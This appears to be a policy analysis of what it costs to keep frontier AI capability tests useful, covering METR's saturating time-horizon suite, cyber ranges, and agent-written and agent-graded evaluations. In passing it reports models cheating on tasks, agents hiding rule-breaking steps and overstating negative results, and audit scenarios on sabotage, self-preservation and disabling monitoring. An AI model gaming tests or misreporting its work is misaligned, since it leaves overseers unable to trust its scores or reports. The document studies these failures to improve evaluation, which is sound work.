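Developers do not publish what their newest models cost to train, so I assume $1 billion for one run, about a twelfth of Anthropic's operating expenses last year. Epoch's whole campaign would then equal 0.02% of the training cost, and fifty rounds at 50 million tokens would equal 0.2%. If training cost only $100 million, the shares would be 0.2% and 2%. On these figures, a company that can afford to train a model can easily afford to test it thoroughly. People who think testing will always be affordable add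 that the amount available for testing grows as training gets more expensive.

That argument is sound for today's tests if the developer pays for them. An inspectorate's budget would depend on its member states' contributions, and would not grow because a developer spent a billion dollars on training. The argument also assumes that testing costs grow no faster than training costs, and there are reasons to doubt that.

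Testing costs more as tasks get longer. To find a model's limit, testers need tasks about as long as its time horizon, and AISI found that the number of tokens a task needs grows in proportion to the time a skilled person takes, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. If horizons double every 4.7 months, the cost of an attempt grows three- to sixfold a year. Testing costs would then stay at the same share of training costs only if training costs also more than tripled every year.

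The starting point for this growth is uncertain, however. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. If token use grows with task length to a power no higher than 1.0, this works only if "thousands" means several hundred thousand. The Last Ones takes an expert 20 hours and a model at least 30 million tokens, so a 40-hour task of the same kind might need only 50 to 60 million. But a recent model used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which models rebuild existing programs, for work that would have taken an engineer weeks. Depending on which guide holds, an attempt at a week-long task on Astra costs under $150 or more than $2,000. In July the frontier was at 14 hours, only one and a half doublings from a 40-hour week, so testers will soon find out which guide is closer.

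*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) gives another reason for caution about such rules. On 500 software tasks, human ratings of difficulty predicted token use only weakly, and 11% of the tasks rated at over an hour used fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes. AISI looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens for each task, over a much wider range of task lengths, so both results can be true. If both are, a budget based on human time would be about right for a large collection of tasks but often wrong for a single task.

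Better models also offset some of the growth. When the horizon rises while the budget stays at 50 million tokens, newer models are doing longer work with the same tokens, so testers need no extra tokens to measure that part of the progress. Falling prices are of limited help. A given level of ability gets cheaper over time, but testers have to buy the newest model, and OpenAI charges two and a half times as much for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

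Frequent releases, however, add to the testers' work. The 12 models that McFadyen and colleagues list came from two companies in about a year. AISI tested two versions of one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, and the newer version did more. Developers can also make several releases from one expensive training run, in which case the later ones cost little to train but as much as ever to test. They can also use less computing power to train a model and more to run it. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computing power can reach the same score with about 25 times as much computing at the time of use. Testers would have to use that much computing too to see what the model can do.

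Cheaper methods can replace part of the work. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) used a small set of ordinary questions to predict agents' scores for about a hundredth of the cost. It is meant for developers comparing models, and a forecast fitted to past models is least reliable for an ability that no past model had. *EarlyEval* (2026) stops an attempt once a classifier can predict the outcome. On three public tests this saved many tokens and kept the rankings, but it is most likely to wrongly stop attempts that would succeed late, like the 8% that AISI found above 10 million tokens.

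*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) proves that results from a few attempts per task, say five, cannot fully determine the score at 500 attempts, however many tasks the tester adds. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), four agent systems kept improving up to 100 million tokens but eventually gained less from continuing a run than from starting again. If that holds for dangerous tasks, testers can at some point stop lengthening attempts and run more of them in parallel instead.

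Some testing costs are unrelated to tokens. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that a client wanted a harder cyber test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. His team would have to buy the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Seventy-one such tasks would cost $3.6 million to $7.1 million before any model attempted one. Using more tokens also doesn't guarantee a better score. In one test of defensive skills in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 came first with about a tenth of the tokens that DeepSeek's models used.

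AISI warned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", a line quoted in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). They are also slow. Epoch's longest successful attempt cost $1,384 and took 84 hours, and at that rate of spending a billion-token attempt on Astra would last about six days. More money buys more attempts at once but does not shorten any of them. Some testers told Axios that they now get days rather than weeks with a model before its release, often through a single connection shared with other testers, which limits how much they can run. With that kind of access, an inspectorate would have to cut its longest attempts short whatever its budget.

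## How fast tests wear out: METR's task suite

A large token budget is wasted on a test that every strong model already passes, so testers need harder tasks and have to build them faster than models improve. The best-documented case is the task suite of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California. Private philanthropies fund most of its work, and the major AI companies give it free computing credits in return for help with testing, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. METR introduced the time horizon as a measure of AI progress in 2025, and Wall Street investors now follow its chart as closely as researchers do. The chart depends on tasks that the newest models sometimes fail, and in 2026 METR ran out of them.

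### From a task to a time horizon

METR's tasks are self-contained pieces of work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and code can check whether an attempt succeeded. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, used 170 of them.

To find out how hard a task is, METR hires people to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as professionals with about five years' experience on average. They get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and try to finish quickly. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in 4, 6 and 9 hours, the task counts as a 6-hour task (the cube root of 4 × 6 × 9). METR leaves out people who give up, which could make the hardest tasks look shorter than they are. It expects its times to be too long overall, because the contractors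 lack the background an employee would have. For some tasks it has no reliable human times and uses experts' estimates instead.

METR next chooses instructions and tools for the model on a small set of practice tasks, then runs it six times on each task in a larger, separate set. It fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. One way to write the curve is

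P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. It is 80% when (t/h)^β equals one quarter, so if β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. The results for Claude Mythos Preview fit that roughly. METR put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives its 80% horizon as 4 hours.

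An evaluation's thousand or so runs should take a day, but in practice the evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, because equipment breaks, tasks need repairs, and people have to check for *reward hacking*, in which a model gets the score without doing the task. METR doesn't have the capacity to test every model. As of August 2026, it had published no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

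Some critics, such as Witkin in *Against the METR graph*, think the whole exercise is unsound because the tasks are contrived and METR timed a very small sample of its own peers. Both are fair objections to reading a 16-hour horizon as 16 hours of an employee's work, and METR also warns against that reading. They matter less for how fast a suite wears out. If every human time were twice too long, every model's horizon would be too, but the doubling time and the ratio of the longest task's length to the best model's horizon would stay the same. An error that grew with task length would be a bigger problem.

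### How the suite ran out in 2026

In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The new tasks narrowed the uncertainty for strong models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the range fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer.

In its progress report for February, METR (2026) already described the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated" and concluded that it would need still longer tasks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 that month, and METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR with too little to set an upper bound. On 8 May METR added Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon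 of "at least 16 hours" and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The first version of the suite had lasted about ten months, and the second reached its limit 99 days after release.

A rough calculation shows why the range is so wide at the top. Suppose that five tasks each take a person 16 hours, and that a model solves three of them. With β at 1, the curve puts its horizon at 24 hours (16 × 0.6/0.4). If the model solves one more, the horizon jumps to 64 hours (16 × 0.8/0.2). METR's full calculation moves less because it also uses the shorter tasks, but when a model solves nearly all of those, the result depends on a handful of long ones. The choice of statistical method then matters more. In March METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, and recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less.

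Cheating made the June result even harder to interpret. METR's horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, a gap equal to a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. The lowest figure isn't obviously the right one for an inspectorate, because a model that breaks a test's rules to get the answer has shown an ability, though not the one the task was meant to measure. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models are cheating more.

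Marcus replied in May, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that the suite had run out only at the 50% success rate and had plenty of room left at 80% or 95%. He is right about the room, because with β at 1 and a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the 95% horizon is about 50 minutes, and the suite has many tasks near that length. A company deciding whether to rely on a model should prefer the stricter figure. An inspectorate looking for danger has less use for it, because an attacker who fails can try again. The stricter rate also adds only a fixed amount of time. Moving from 50% to 80% adds two doublings, or eight months when the horizon doubles every four, and then the suite runs out again.

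### A 32-step network

The same thing happened with The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's test network, where a model completed the full 32-step attack soon after the institute set it. Unlike METR's tasks, a range like this lets testers count the steps a model completes, so they can compare models long before one reaches the end.

Tests that require a long chain of steps can also wear out suddenly. Suppose a model succeeds at each step independently and one failure ends the attempt. At 90% per step, it finishes 32 steps about 3% of the time. At 95% it finishes 19% of the time, and at 98% more than half the time. Real agents can recover from mistakes, so the true figures are probably higher, but the pattern explains how a range can look out of reach for one generation of models and routine for the next. Inspectors would get some warning of this if they counted completed steps, but almost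 none if they recorded only complete successes.

A model solved the institute's harder network, Zero Energy, the first time it was used, so the network was never useful for measuring the strongest models' limits.

### What replaced METR's suite

On 20 November, METR published new measurements of public models' abilities that could speed up AI research. The full title of the paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". Some of the new tasks are more open-ended than the old ones, and METR estimates that some would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing a report in The Information, puts the time horizon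 of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a human working week, and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. Both figures are second-hand, but they agree fairly well with METR's earlier ones. The increase from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February to 40 hours for Astra in September is about 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one every four months.

For 196 days, between the notice of 8 May and the November post, METR had no published suite that could measure the best models with confidence. The frontier's horizon would have roughly tripled in that time. METR had said in January that it was already working on more long tasks, so the whole effort may have taken nearly ten months. It probably didn't occupy the staff full-time, since METR also spent 11 weeks that year examining Anthropic's internal data.

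The open-ended tasks may last longer than the rest. In one, METR's staff rated evaluations that models had designed and judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models still have plenty of room to improve on tests like these, but people have to do the marking, and two careful markers can disagree. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the change and said the field still needs much more work of this kind.

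METR also tried a measure with no pass mark. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more than people below that budget and less above it. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. It interviewed two leading contributors and estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% gain in speed. Six models worked on the problem with up to $10,000 a run. Two of the older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. The highest expenditure horizon was $3,300.

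A contest like this wears out slowly because there is usually some further gain to find, and the volunteers' record provides a human comparison for very little money. But it has weaknesses as a test of danger. The estimate of the human cost comes from two interviews and an AI model's estimate, and METR calls it very uncertain. Few dangerous abilities have a public contest, and where one exists, developers could train their models on its record.

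### What new tasks cost

METR hasn't published a price per task, but the cost of timing people on the tasks can be estimated. If the best models have a horizon of 40 hours, a suite needs some tasks of about 160 hours, or a month of full-time work, to leave room to measure better models. At $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed for the speedrun, timing one person on such a task costs $24,000, and timing three costs $72,000. Doing this for 30 tasks, about as many as the January suite had at eight hours or longer, would cost $2.2 million. That excludes writing the tasks, checking them and paying for failed attempts.

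The sum is about 2.5% of the British institute's annual budget, so a state could easily afford it once. But the tasks have to get longer as frontier models improve. If the models' time horizon doubles every four months, a set of 30 tasks would cost eight times as much a year later, or about $17 million, and each task would take contractors eight months instead of one.

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, invited proposals for tests that would resist saturation, because models were nearing the maximum score on existing ones. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the best model's score had risen from 56% to 87.7%, while experts scored 69.7%. The foundation wanted tasks that challenge world-class experts and take them days or longer, and it expected to pay $200,000 to $5 million for each project over six months to two years.

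For cyber tests, the materials can cost as much as the people. Chris Canal of EquiStamp expects to pay $50,000 to $100,000 for each unpublished software flaw, about what it costs to time three people on a month-long task. The flaw can also lose its value at any time, because once the software's maker repairs it and publishes the details, a model can look up the answer. A responsible tester would want to tell the maker straight away. Axios reports that one AI company told Canal its model could find new flaws by itself on the open internet. That would save the purchase price, but the testers would have a model looking for holes in software that other people depend on.

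### How long a suite lasts

The useful life of a suite depends on how far ahead its builders aim. Let H be the frontier's time horizon on the day they start, and let the longest task take k times as long as that. After t months the frontier's horizon is H × 2^(t/T), where T is the doubling time. It reaches the longest task when 2^(t/T) = k, which happens after T × log₂(k) months. If building takes B months, the time left after release is

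U = T × log₂(k) − B.

Suppose a suite takes six months to build and its longest task is four times the frontier's horizon when work starts. The horizon reaches that task after two doublings. If it doubles every four months, the suite lasts eight months from the start of work and so has two months of useful life after release, but if it doubles every three months, the suite has no useful life after release. The table gives the useful life in months after release for longer tasks and other doubling times, assuming the same six months of building.

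| Doubling time | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.6 months | 1.2 | 4.8 | 8.4 |
| 4 months | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 8 months | 10 | 18 | 26 |

Each doubling of k adds one doubling time to the suite's life, and each month saved in building it adds one month. If the horizon doubled every four months and the suite took the two years that Open Philanthropy allowed, its longest task would have to be 64 times as long as the frontier's horizon at the start of the project just to be hard enough at release.

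To always have a fresh suite, an inspectorate would need about B/U suites (build time divided by useful life) under construction at once. If a suite takes six months to build and stays useful for two, that means three teams. If it stays useful for ten, one team is enough, which favors building tasks much longer than current models can reliably complete. But very long tasks provide little information at first. With β at 1, a model succeeds at a task 16 times its horizon about 6% of the time, so nearly all the results would be failures and wouldn't distinguish one model from another. The suite would also need tasks at every length between current models' horizons and its longest tasks.

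METR's January suite can be used to check the formula. At its release, the best model, GPT-5.2, had a horizon of about six hours, and the suite was reliable up to 16 hours. At four months per doubling, that gap of 1.4 doublings should have kept the suite useful for five to six months, but it lasted just over three. Progress comes in separate releases, so one strong model can use up much of a suite's life in a day. For example, Opus 4.6 doubled GPT-5.2's estimated horizon in two months.

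### What would break the formula

The formula assumes that the doubling time stays constant, but there is evidence that it may not. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's staff concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own models, although the company redacted most of the evidence. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which greater spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Whatever the cause, if the doubling time falls from four months to two halfway through a six-month project with k at 4, the suite wears out about two weeks before its release.

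Test builders also need to know how capable the best models are, including unreleased ones. METR's measurements cover public models, but its staff saw results for three internal Anthropic models that were better than anything released. If a company's best internal model is one doubling ahead of the public frontier, tasks that look four times too hard are only twice too hard. At a doubling time of four months, the suite loses four months of useful life. Early access to internal models is therefore valuable to the people who write tests as well as to those who run them.

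The calculation also assumes that a suite stays useful until the horizon reaches its longest task. METR still had five tasks of 16 hours or more when it issued the May notice, so a few very long tasks don't extend the range by much. A builder should calculate k from the longest length at which the suite still has plenty of tasks, perhaps a dozen or more, and not count on longer tasks to add much range.

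The formula also assumes that building time doesn't depend on the length of the tasks, which is wrong when people have to be timed from start to finish. A person works about 160 hours a month, and a long task can't be split between people, so timing the longest task takes k × H/160 months however many people the inspectorate hires. Suppose this is added to the six months. With the frontier at 40 hours and a doubling time of four months, the useful life is one month at k = 4. It peaks at a little over six months when the longest task is about 20 times the frontier's horizon, and then falls, because the extra timing takes more months than the extra difficulty adds. Once the frontier reaches 160 hours, two doublings later, no choice of k gives a useful life.

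Testers can avoid this limit by asking experts how long a task would take, as METR already does for some tasks. However, a horizon based on estimates is easier to dispute, and a developer facing a restriction would have a strong incentive to do so. Testers could also run long tasks without measuring or estimating how long humans take, and report only whether the model succeeded. That may be enough if the task itself is what states fear.

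Tests can wear out without any gain in model ability if their tasks leak into training data. METR therefore tests open-weight models only through computing providers that keep no data from its private tasks. Amin Karbasi, the chief AI scientist for security at Cisco, told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, companies may be training on it. An inspectorate would be especially exposed to leaks, because its member states would want to see the tasks behind a finding, and each copy could leak. It would also need one set of tasks for choosing a model's tools and instructions and another for the test itself, since reusing the same tasks would make the test unfair. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* recommends keeping the two sets apart.

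### Using real work as the test

Researchers inside an AI company bring new tasks every day, so the supply never runs out. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often its agents complete real research tasks on their own. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These rates are far lower than METR's chart implies for models with a horizon of a working week. Naam estimates that the 80% horizon on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for faulty or ambiguous tasks, and 9 minutes at Google. He concludes that projections from benchmarks overstate the horizon by 33 times at OpenAI and 41 times at Google.

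A rough fit of METR's curve to the two groups of OpenAI tasks, using the middle of each range as the task length, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling time of about five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are loose because there are only two groups and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the tasks in the shorter group. They suggest that Naam and METR can both be right, because models are getting much better at sometimes finishing longer work and only slightly better at finishing short work reliably. Under the formula, a suite meant to measure reliability would therefore last much longer than one meant to catch the first success at something dangerous.

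An inspectorate could ask companies for records like these and compare them every month without writing any tasks itself. Few researchers break into networks or design pathogens as part of their work, so the tasks would cover only the risk that AI speeds up its own development, which is a serious gap. The company would also supply the tasks, the estimates of human time and the judgement of success, so an inspector would need to see a sample of the original work to check any of them.

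## AI agents that write and run tests

If a new test suite stays useful for only a few months, an inspectorate has to build the next one quickly, and the obvious way is to use agents. Agents can turn a written scenario into hundreds of test runs overnight, but they help much less in deciding whether the scenario was worth testing or what the results mean.

### Choosing the threat

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a tool for automated audits of how models behave. A researcher writes a *seed instruction*, a short description of a scenario. In one, a hospital's AI system reads a memo warning that administrators will shut down any system that recommends expensive treatments, and the system can switch off their monitoring. An auditor model plays the hospital's staff, makes up the files and software, and talks to the tested model over many turns, going back to try another approach when one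 fails. A judge model then scores the transcript on points such as whether the tested model deceived anyone.

Building one such scenario by hand takes substantial engineering. Anthropic claims that Petri, a tool it developed, lets a researcher try out an idea with only minutes of effort. According to Anthropic, AISI made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that it is independent of any AI company.

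People still supply the ideas for test scenarios. Anthropic's researchers found that models were weak at inventing scenarios from scratch, though good at turning one into many variants. The company has had to keep adding scenarios, and its *Petri 2.0* (2026) brought 70 new ones three months after the first release. An inspectorate would choose scenarios more slowly than a company, because its member states would have to agree on which dangers matter, and agents can't do much to speed up that negotiation.

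### Writing the tasks

Once someone has named a behaviour to look for, agents can write a test for it in days. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe *Bloom*, a system in which one agent studies the behaviour, another invents scenarios, a third acts them out with the tested model and a fourth scores the transcripts. They took a few days to devise, refine and generate tests for four behaviours, including sabotage and self-preservation, then ran them on 16 models. To check the method, they used written instructions to give models ten hidden quirks, and Bloom distinguished the altered model from the normal one for nine of them. The exception was self-promotion, which the normal model did just as much.

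Bloom is much less useful for the capability tests that an inspectorate needs most. Gupta and colleagues warn that it is poorly suited to checking whether code works or a task is complete. It also simulates the software around the model, so any break-in would be simulated too.

Agents do worse when they write tests of ability. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), 65% of the evaluations an AI system generated ran and gave substantive results on the first attempt. *AutoSciBench* (2026) reports better results in science, where machine-made tests were harder than the hand-made originals in three fields and scored higher on average for quality. Harder tests are useful when the old ones have become too easy, but a test can also be hard because it is confusing.

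The most demanding trial so far, in *EvalBuilder* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), checked whether an agent's test ranks models correctly. Zhu and colleagues gave each of five agents 16 hours to write a cheap substitute for an expensive public test. They used two public tests, one of software repairs and one of command-line work. The agents could see how seven models had scored on the original and could query those models as often as they liked. Zhu and colleagues then ran the substitutes on those seven models and on three the agents had never seen.

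The best substitute, written by Claude Opus 4.7, ordered 31 of 45 pairs of models correctly (69%), where chance would give half. Six of the ten substitutes also understated the differences between models by more than half. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's substitute for the software test ordered 14 of 20 pairs of familiar models correctly, but only 3 of 22 pairs that included an unfamiliar one. The second figure is the relevant one for an inspectorate, which mostly tests models its agents have never seen. Its agents would also have a harder job, because a test for a new danger has no expensive original to copy.

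### Checking them

Mistakes in tests are common, and people find them slowly. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a test of the values that agents act on, used an automated process to produce 450 simulated environments. Psychologists then audited them for realism and consistency, and 394 remained after repairs and the removal of duplicates.

Many faults show up only in the record of a test run. In a run with a budget of 50 million tokens, the agent may write a million tokens itself, or about 750,000 words, which would take a person some 50 hours to read. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, calculate that people would have to read about 75 records without finding a fault to conclude that it affects fewer than 5% of runs. Reading 75 records of that length would take one person about two years of full-time work.

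Mohl and colleagues, who include AISI staff, built AI scanners to do the reading. The scanners looked for four faults: answers the model can find, broken tools, tasks a model can pass by guessing, and unclear instructions about the answer's format. The scanners found real problems in five widely used tests. In one, a model had to rerun a study and report the label on a line in the final graph, but the label was in the plotting code, so the model could answer without running anything.

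The scanners' reliability varied widely. With GPT-5.4, they caught 93% of the guessable tasks that human reviewers confirmed, and wrongly flagged 14% of the clean runs. They also caught 74% of the broken tools, but the published scores imply that only about one in six of those alarms was real. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, they caught only 17% of the broken tools. Many of the false alarms occurred because the scanner lacked context, such as the fact that the test's designers had left some software uninstalled on purpose. Scanners can therefore help people decide which records to read first, but they cannot certify that a test is sound.

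Inspect Evals, a public library of tests for which AISI funded development and maintenance, shows how much checking remains after someone has written a test. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how volunteers added published tests to the library. Five to ten engineers worked with a project manager for five weeks, checked each other's work in pairs, and ran leading models to see whether the scores came within 5% of the published ones. They often didn't, because the original researchers had left out settings. To save money, volunteers often ran only 10–20% of the tasks or stopped at $100, and someone had to repeat the manual checks whenever a test changed.

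The Inspect Evals library grew from more than 70 tests in July 2025 to more than 200 by the time AISI described it in its engineering playbook. It now has agent workflows that review tests, prepare them for submission and check them against the standards that an agent can judge. Even so, Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* accepts code only from people the maintainers have approved in advance and asks everyone else to submit problem reports with logs. A plausible reason is that agents have made code faster to write, but maintainers still have to spend time reviewing it.

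### Running them

Agents save the most time in writing and running tests. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra money for processors and full web access. They completed all the engineering without human help, including setting up and running the experiments.

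Agents are also good at elicitation, at least when they have a score to improve. The clearest evidence comes from a related problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents retrain small models to remove ten faults, such as deception and flattery. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, checked its score and tried again. Model use cost about $4 an hour per agent, or at most about $960 for each fault, plus the cost of processors. The company paid its human researchers $150 an hour.

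For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each proposing methods. The agents' best methods beat the researchers' best on all seven faults for which the researchers had proposed any, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores and so partly luck. An inspectorate could use the same loop to have agents search for the instructions and tools that get the most out of a tested model. Its agents couldn't retrain a closed model, as Chen's agents retrained theirs, without the model's parameters or a retraining service from the developer.

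Agents that write and run tests need infrastructure. According to the playbook, AISI spent two years building a system with five layers: the testing framework, closed environments for untrusted code, controlled connections to the companies' models, the researchers' own workspace, and supercomputers that run the largest open-weight models. Much of it is now public. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, dropped its own framework after trying AISI's for three months, and METR built its platform on AISI's framework. A new inspectorate could also start with AISI's public tools, which might save it more time in its first year than agents would.

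### Grading

An AI judge can mark as well as people when it has a detailed marking scheme. For *AgencyBench* (2026), four experts and an AI judge marked the same 50 tasks, and their agreement reached a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On Bloom's looser question of how strongly a model showed some behaviour, the best judge's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts, and the next best judge's had a correlation of 0.75. AI marking takes minutes instead of days, so a tester can mark everything several times. Anthropic's first Petri trial used five models as auditors and the same five as judges, which produced 2,775 scores for each of the 14 models tested.

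The trial also produced slight evidence that some judges favour models from their own family. That would be a problem for an inspectorate whose evaluator model comes from a company it inspects. The inspectorate could average the scores of judges from several companies, as Anthropic did, but it would have to pay for all of them.

### Judging the result

The researchers who had spent months on the same questions reviewed the two papers that the agents wrote for Kirgis and colleagues. They scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. When one project was repeated with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same failures occurred.

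Those failures would matter a great deal in a test report. The agents presented weak negative results as solid findings, and most of the reassuring statements in a capability report are negative results, such as that the model could not complete the attack. The agents also stopped with more than half their model budget unspent, despite instructions to use it, and a tester who stops early will underestimate what a model can do. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats and carried on in the same direction.

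Kirgis and colleagues based their result on only two papers, because expert grading takes days. The graders knew that agents had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Both models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so newer agents may do better. The result still fits the pattern in the other studies, where agents do well when they can see from a score whether they are succeeding and badly when they have to decide what would count as success.

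*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss, leaving everyone falsely confident. The paper is about AI safety research, but its argument applies equally to test reports. Agents can also cheat. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a lucky score, and some hid a step that broke the rules. A monitor can catch such tricks only if someone has set it up to look for them.

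### Why testers might speed up with the frontier

The optimistic argument is that testing is mostly software work, and each new model is better at software work than the last. An inspectorate that uses the newest model would get the same improvement as the developer, so it should produce tests faster whenever developers produce models faster. It also would not need to match the laboratories' salaries, because agents at $4 an hour could do most of the work it would otherwise hire people to do.

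That conclusion depends on how much of the work agents can speed up. Suppose people must do a share *s* of a project, and agents do the rest *a* times as fast as people did. The project then takes *s* + (1 − *s*)/*a* of its old time. The table applies this formula to a test suite that used to take six months to build.

| Share left to people | Agents twice as fast | Agents ten times as fast | Agents instant |
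|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 months | 1.1 months | 0.6 months |
| 25% | 3.8 months | 2.0 months | 1.5 months |
| 50% | 4.5 months | 3.3 months | 3.0 months |

If the frontier's doubling time fell from four months to two, testers would have to halve their build time to three months to keep up. If people still did a tenth of the work, agents would have to do the rest a little over twice as fast. If people did a quarter, agents would have to be three times as fast. If people did half, testers would only just meet the three-month target even if agents did their share instantly. Training runs and processor shortages also slow developers, which limits how far the doubling time can fall. Nobody has published a breakdown of the time a test project takes, so the share left to people is a guess, but people clearly still have to do several of the steps.

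### What stays slow

Timing people on test tasks is the clearest example of work that agents don't speed up, because strong models have to be tested on long tasks, which take people just as long to complete when an agent has written them.

Laboratory work is slow for a similar reason. To find out whether a model's advice would help an amateur grow a virus, someone has to recruit amateurs, get safety approval and wait for cells to grow. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes the same kind of delay in a harmless experiment. An agent took about 45 minutes and $25 to build a simple breathing-exercise app and submit it to Apple's App Store. It then waited ten days for Apple's review, spending another $975 checking for the answer. An agent ten times as fast would have submitted the app only about 40 minutes sooner.

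Classified information also slows the work. The best tests of whether a model can help with weapons contain details that governments classify, and testers can't send those details to a company's servers. Either people with security clearance have to write these tests, or the inspectorate has to run its agents on its own computers, which means using open-weight models.

People also have to confirm that an automated checker is right before states rely on it. Mohl and colleagues estimate that they would need about 100 confirmed faults to measure a checker's hit rate properly. If one run in ten has a fault, a person has to review 1,000 runs to find 100. The team chose records that were likely to contain faults and still found it hard to reach that number. Better checkers would make this harder, because the faults they miss would be rare and subtle, and so take longer to find.

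### The evaluator gap

The hopeful argument also depends on the tester having the newest model. Even an inspectorate that buys the best released model has an evaluator gap equal to the time the developer has already been using its next model internally. The gap is larger for an inspectorate limited to open-weight models, because its tasks are secret or because a state has cut off its access to closed ones.

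AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the best measurement of the gap between open-weight and closed models. AISI ran two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short cyber tasks and on simulated networks, then looked for earlier closed models that did equally well. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. On The Last Ones, the 32-step network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

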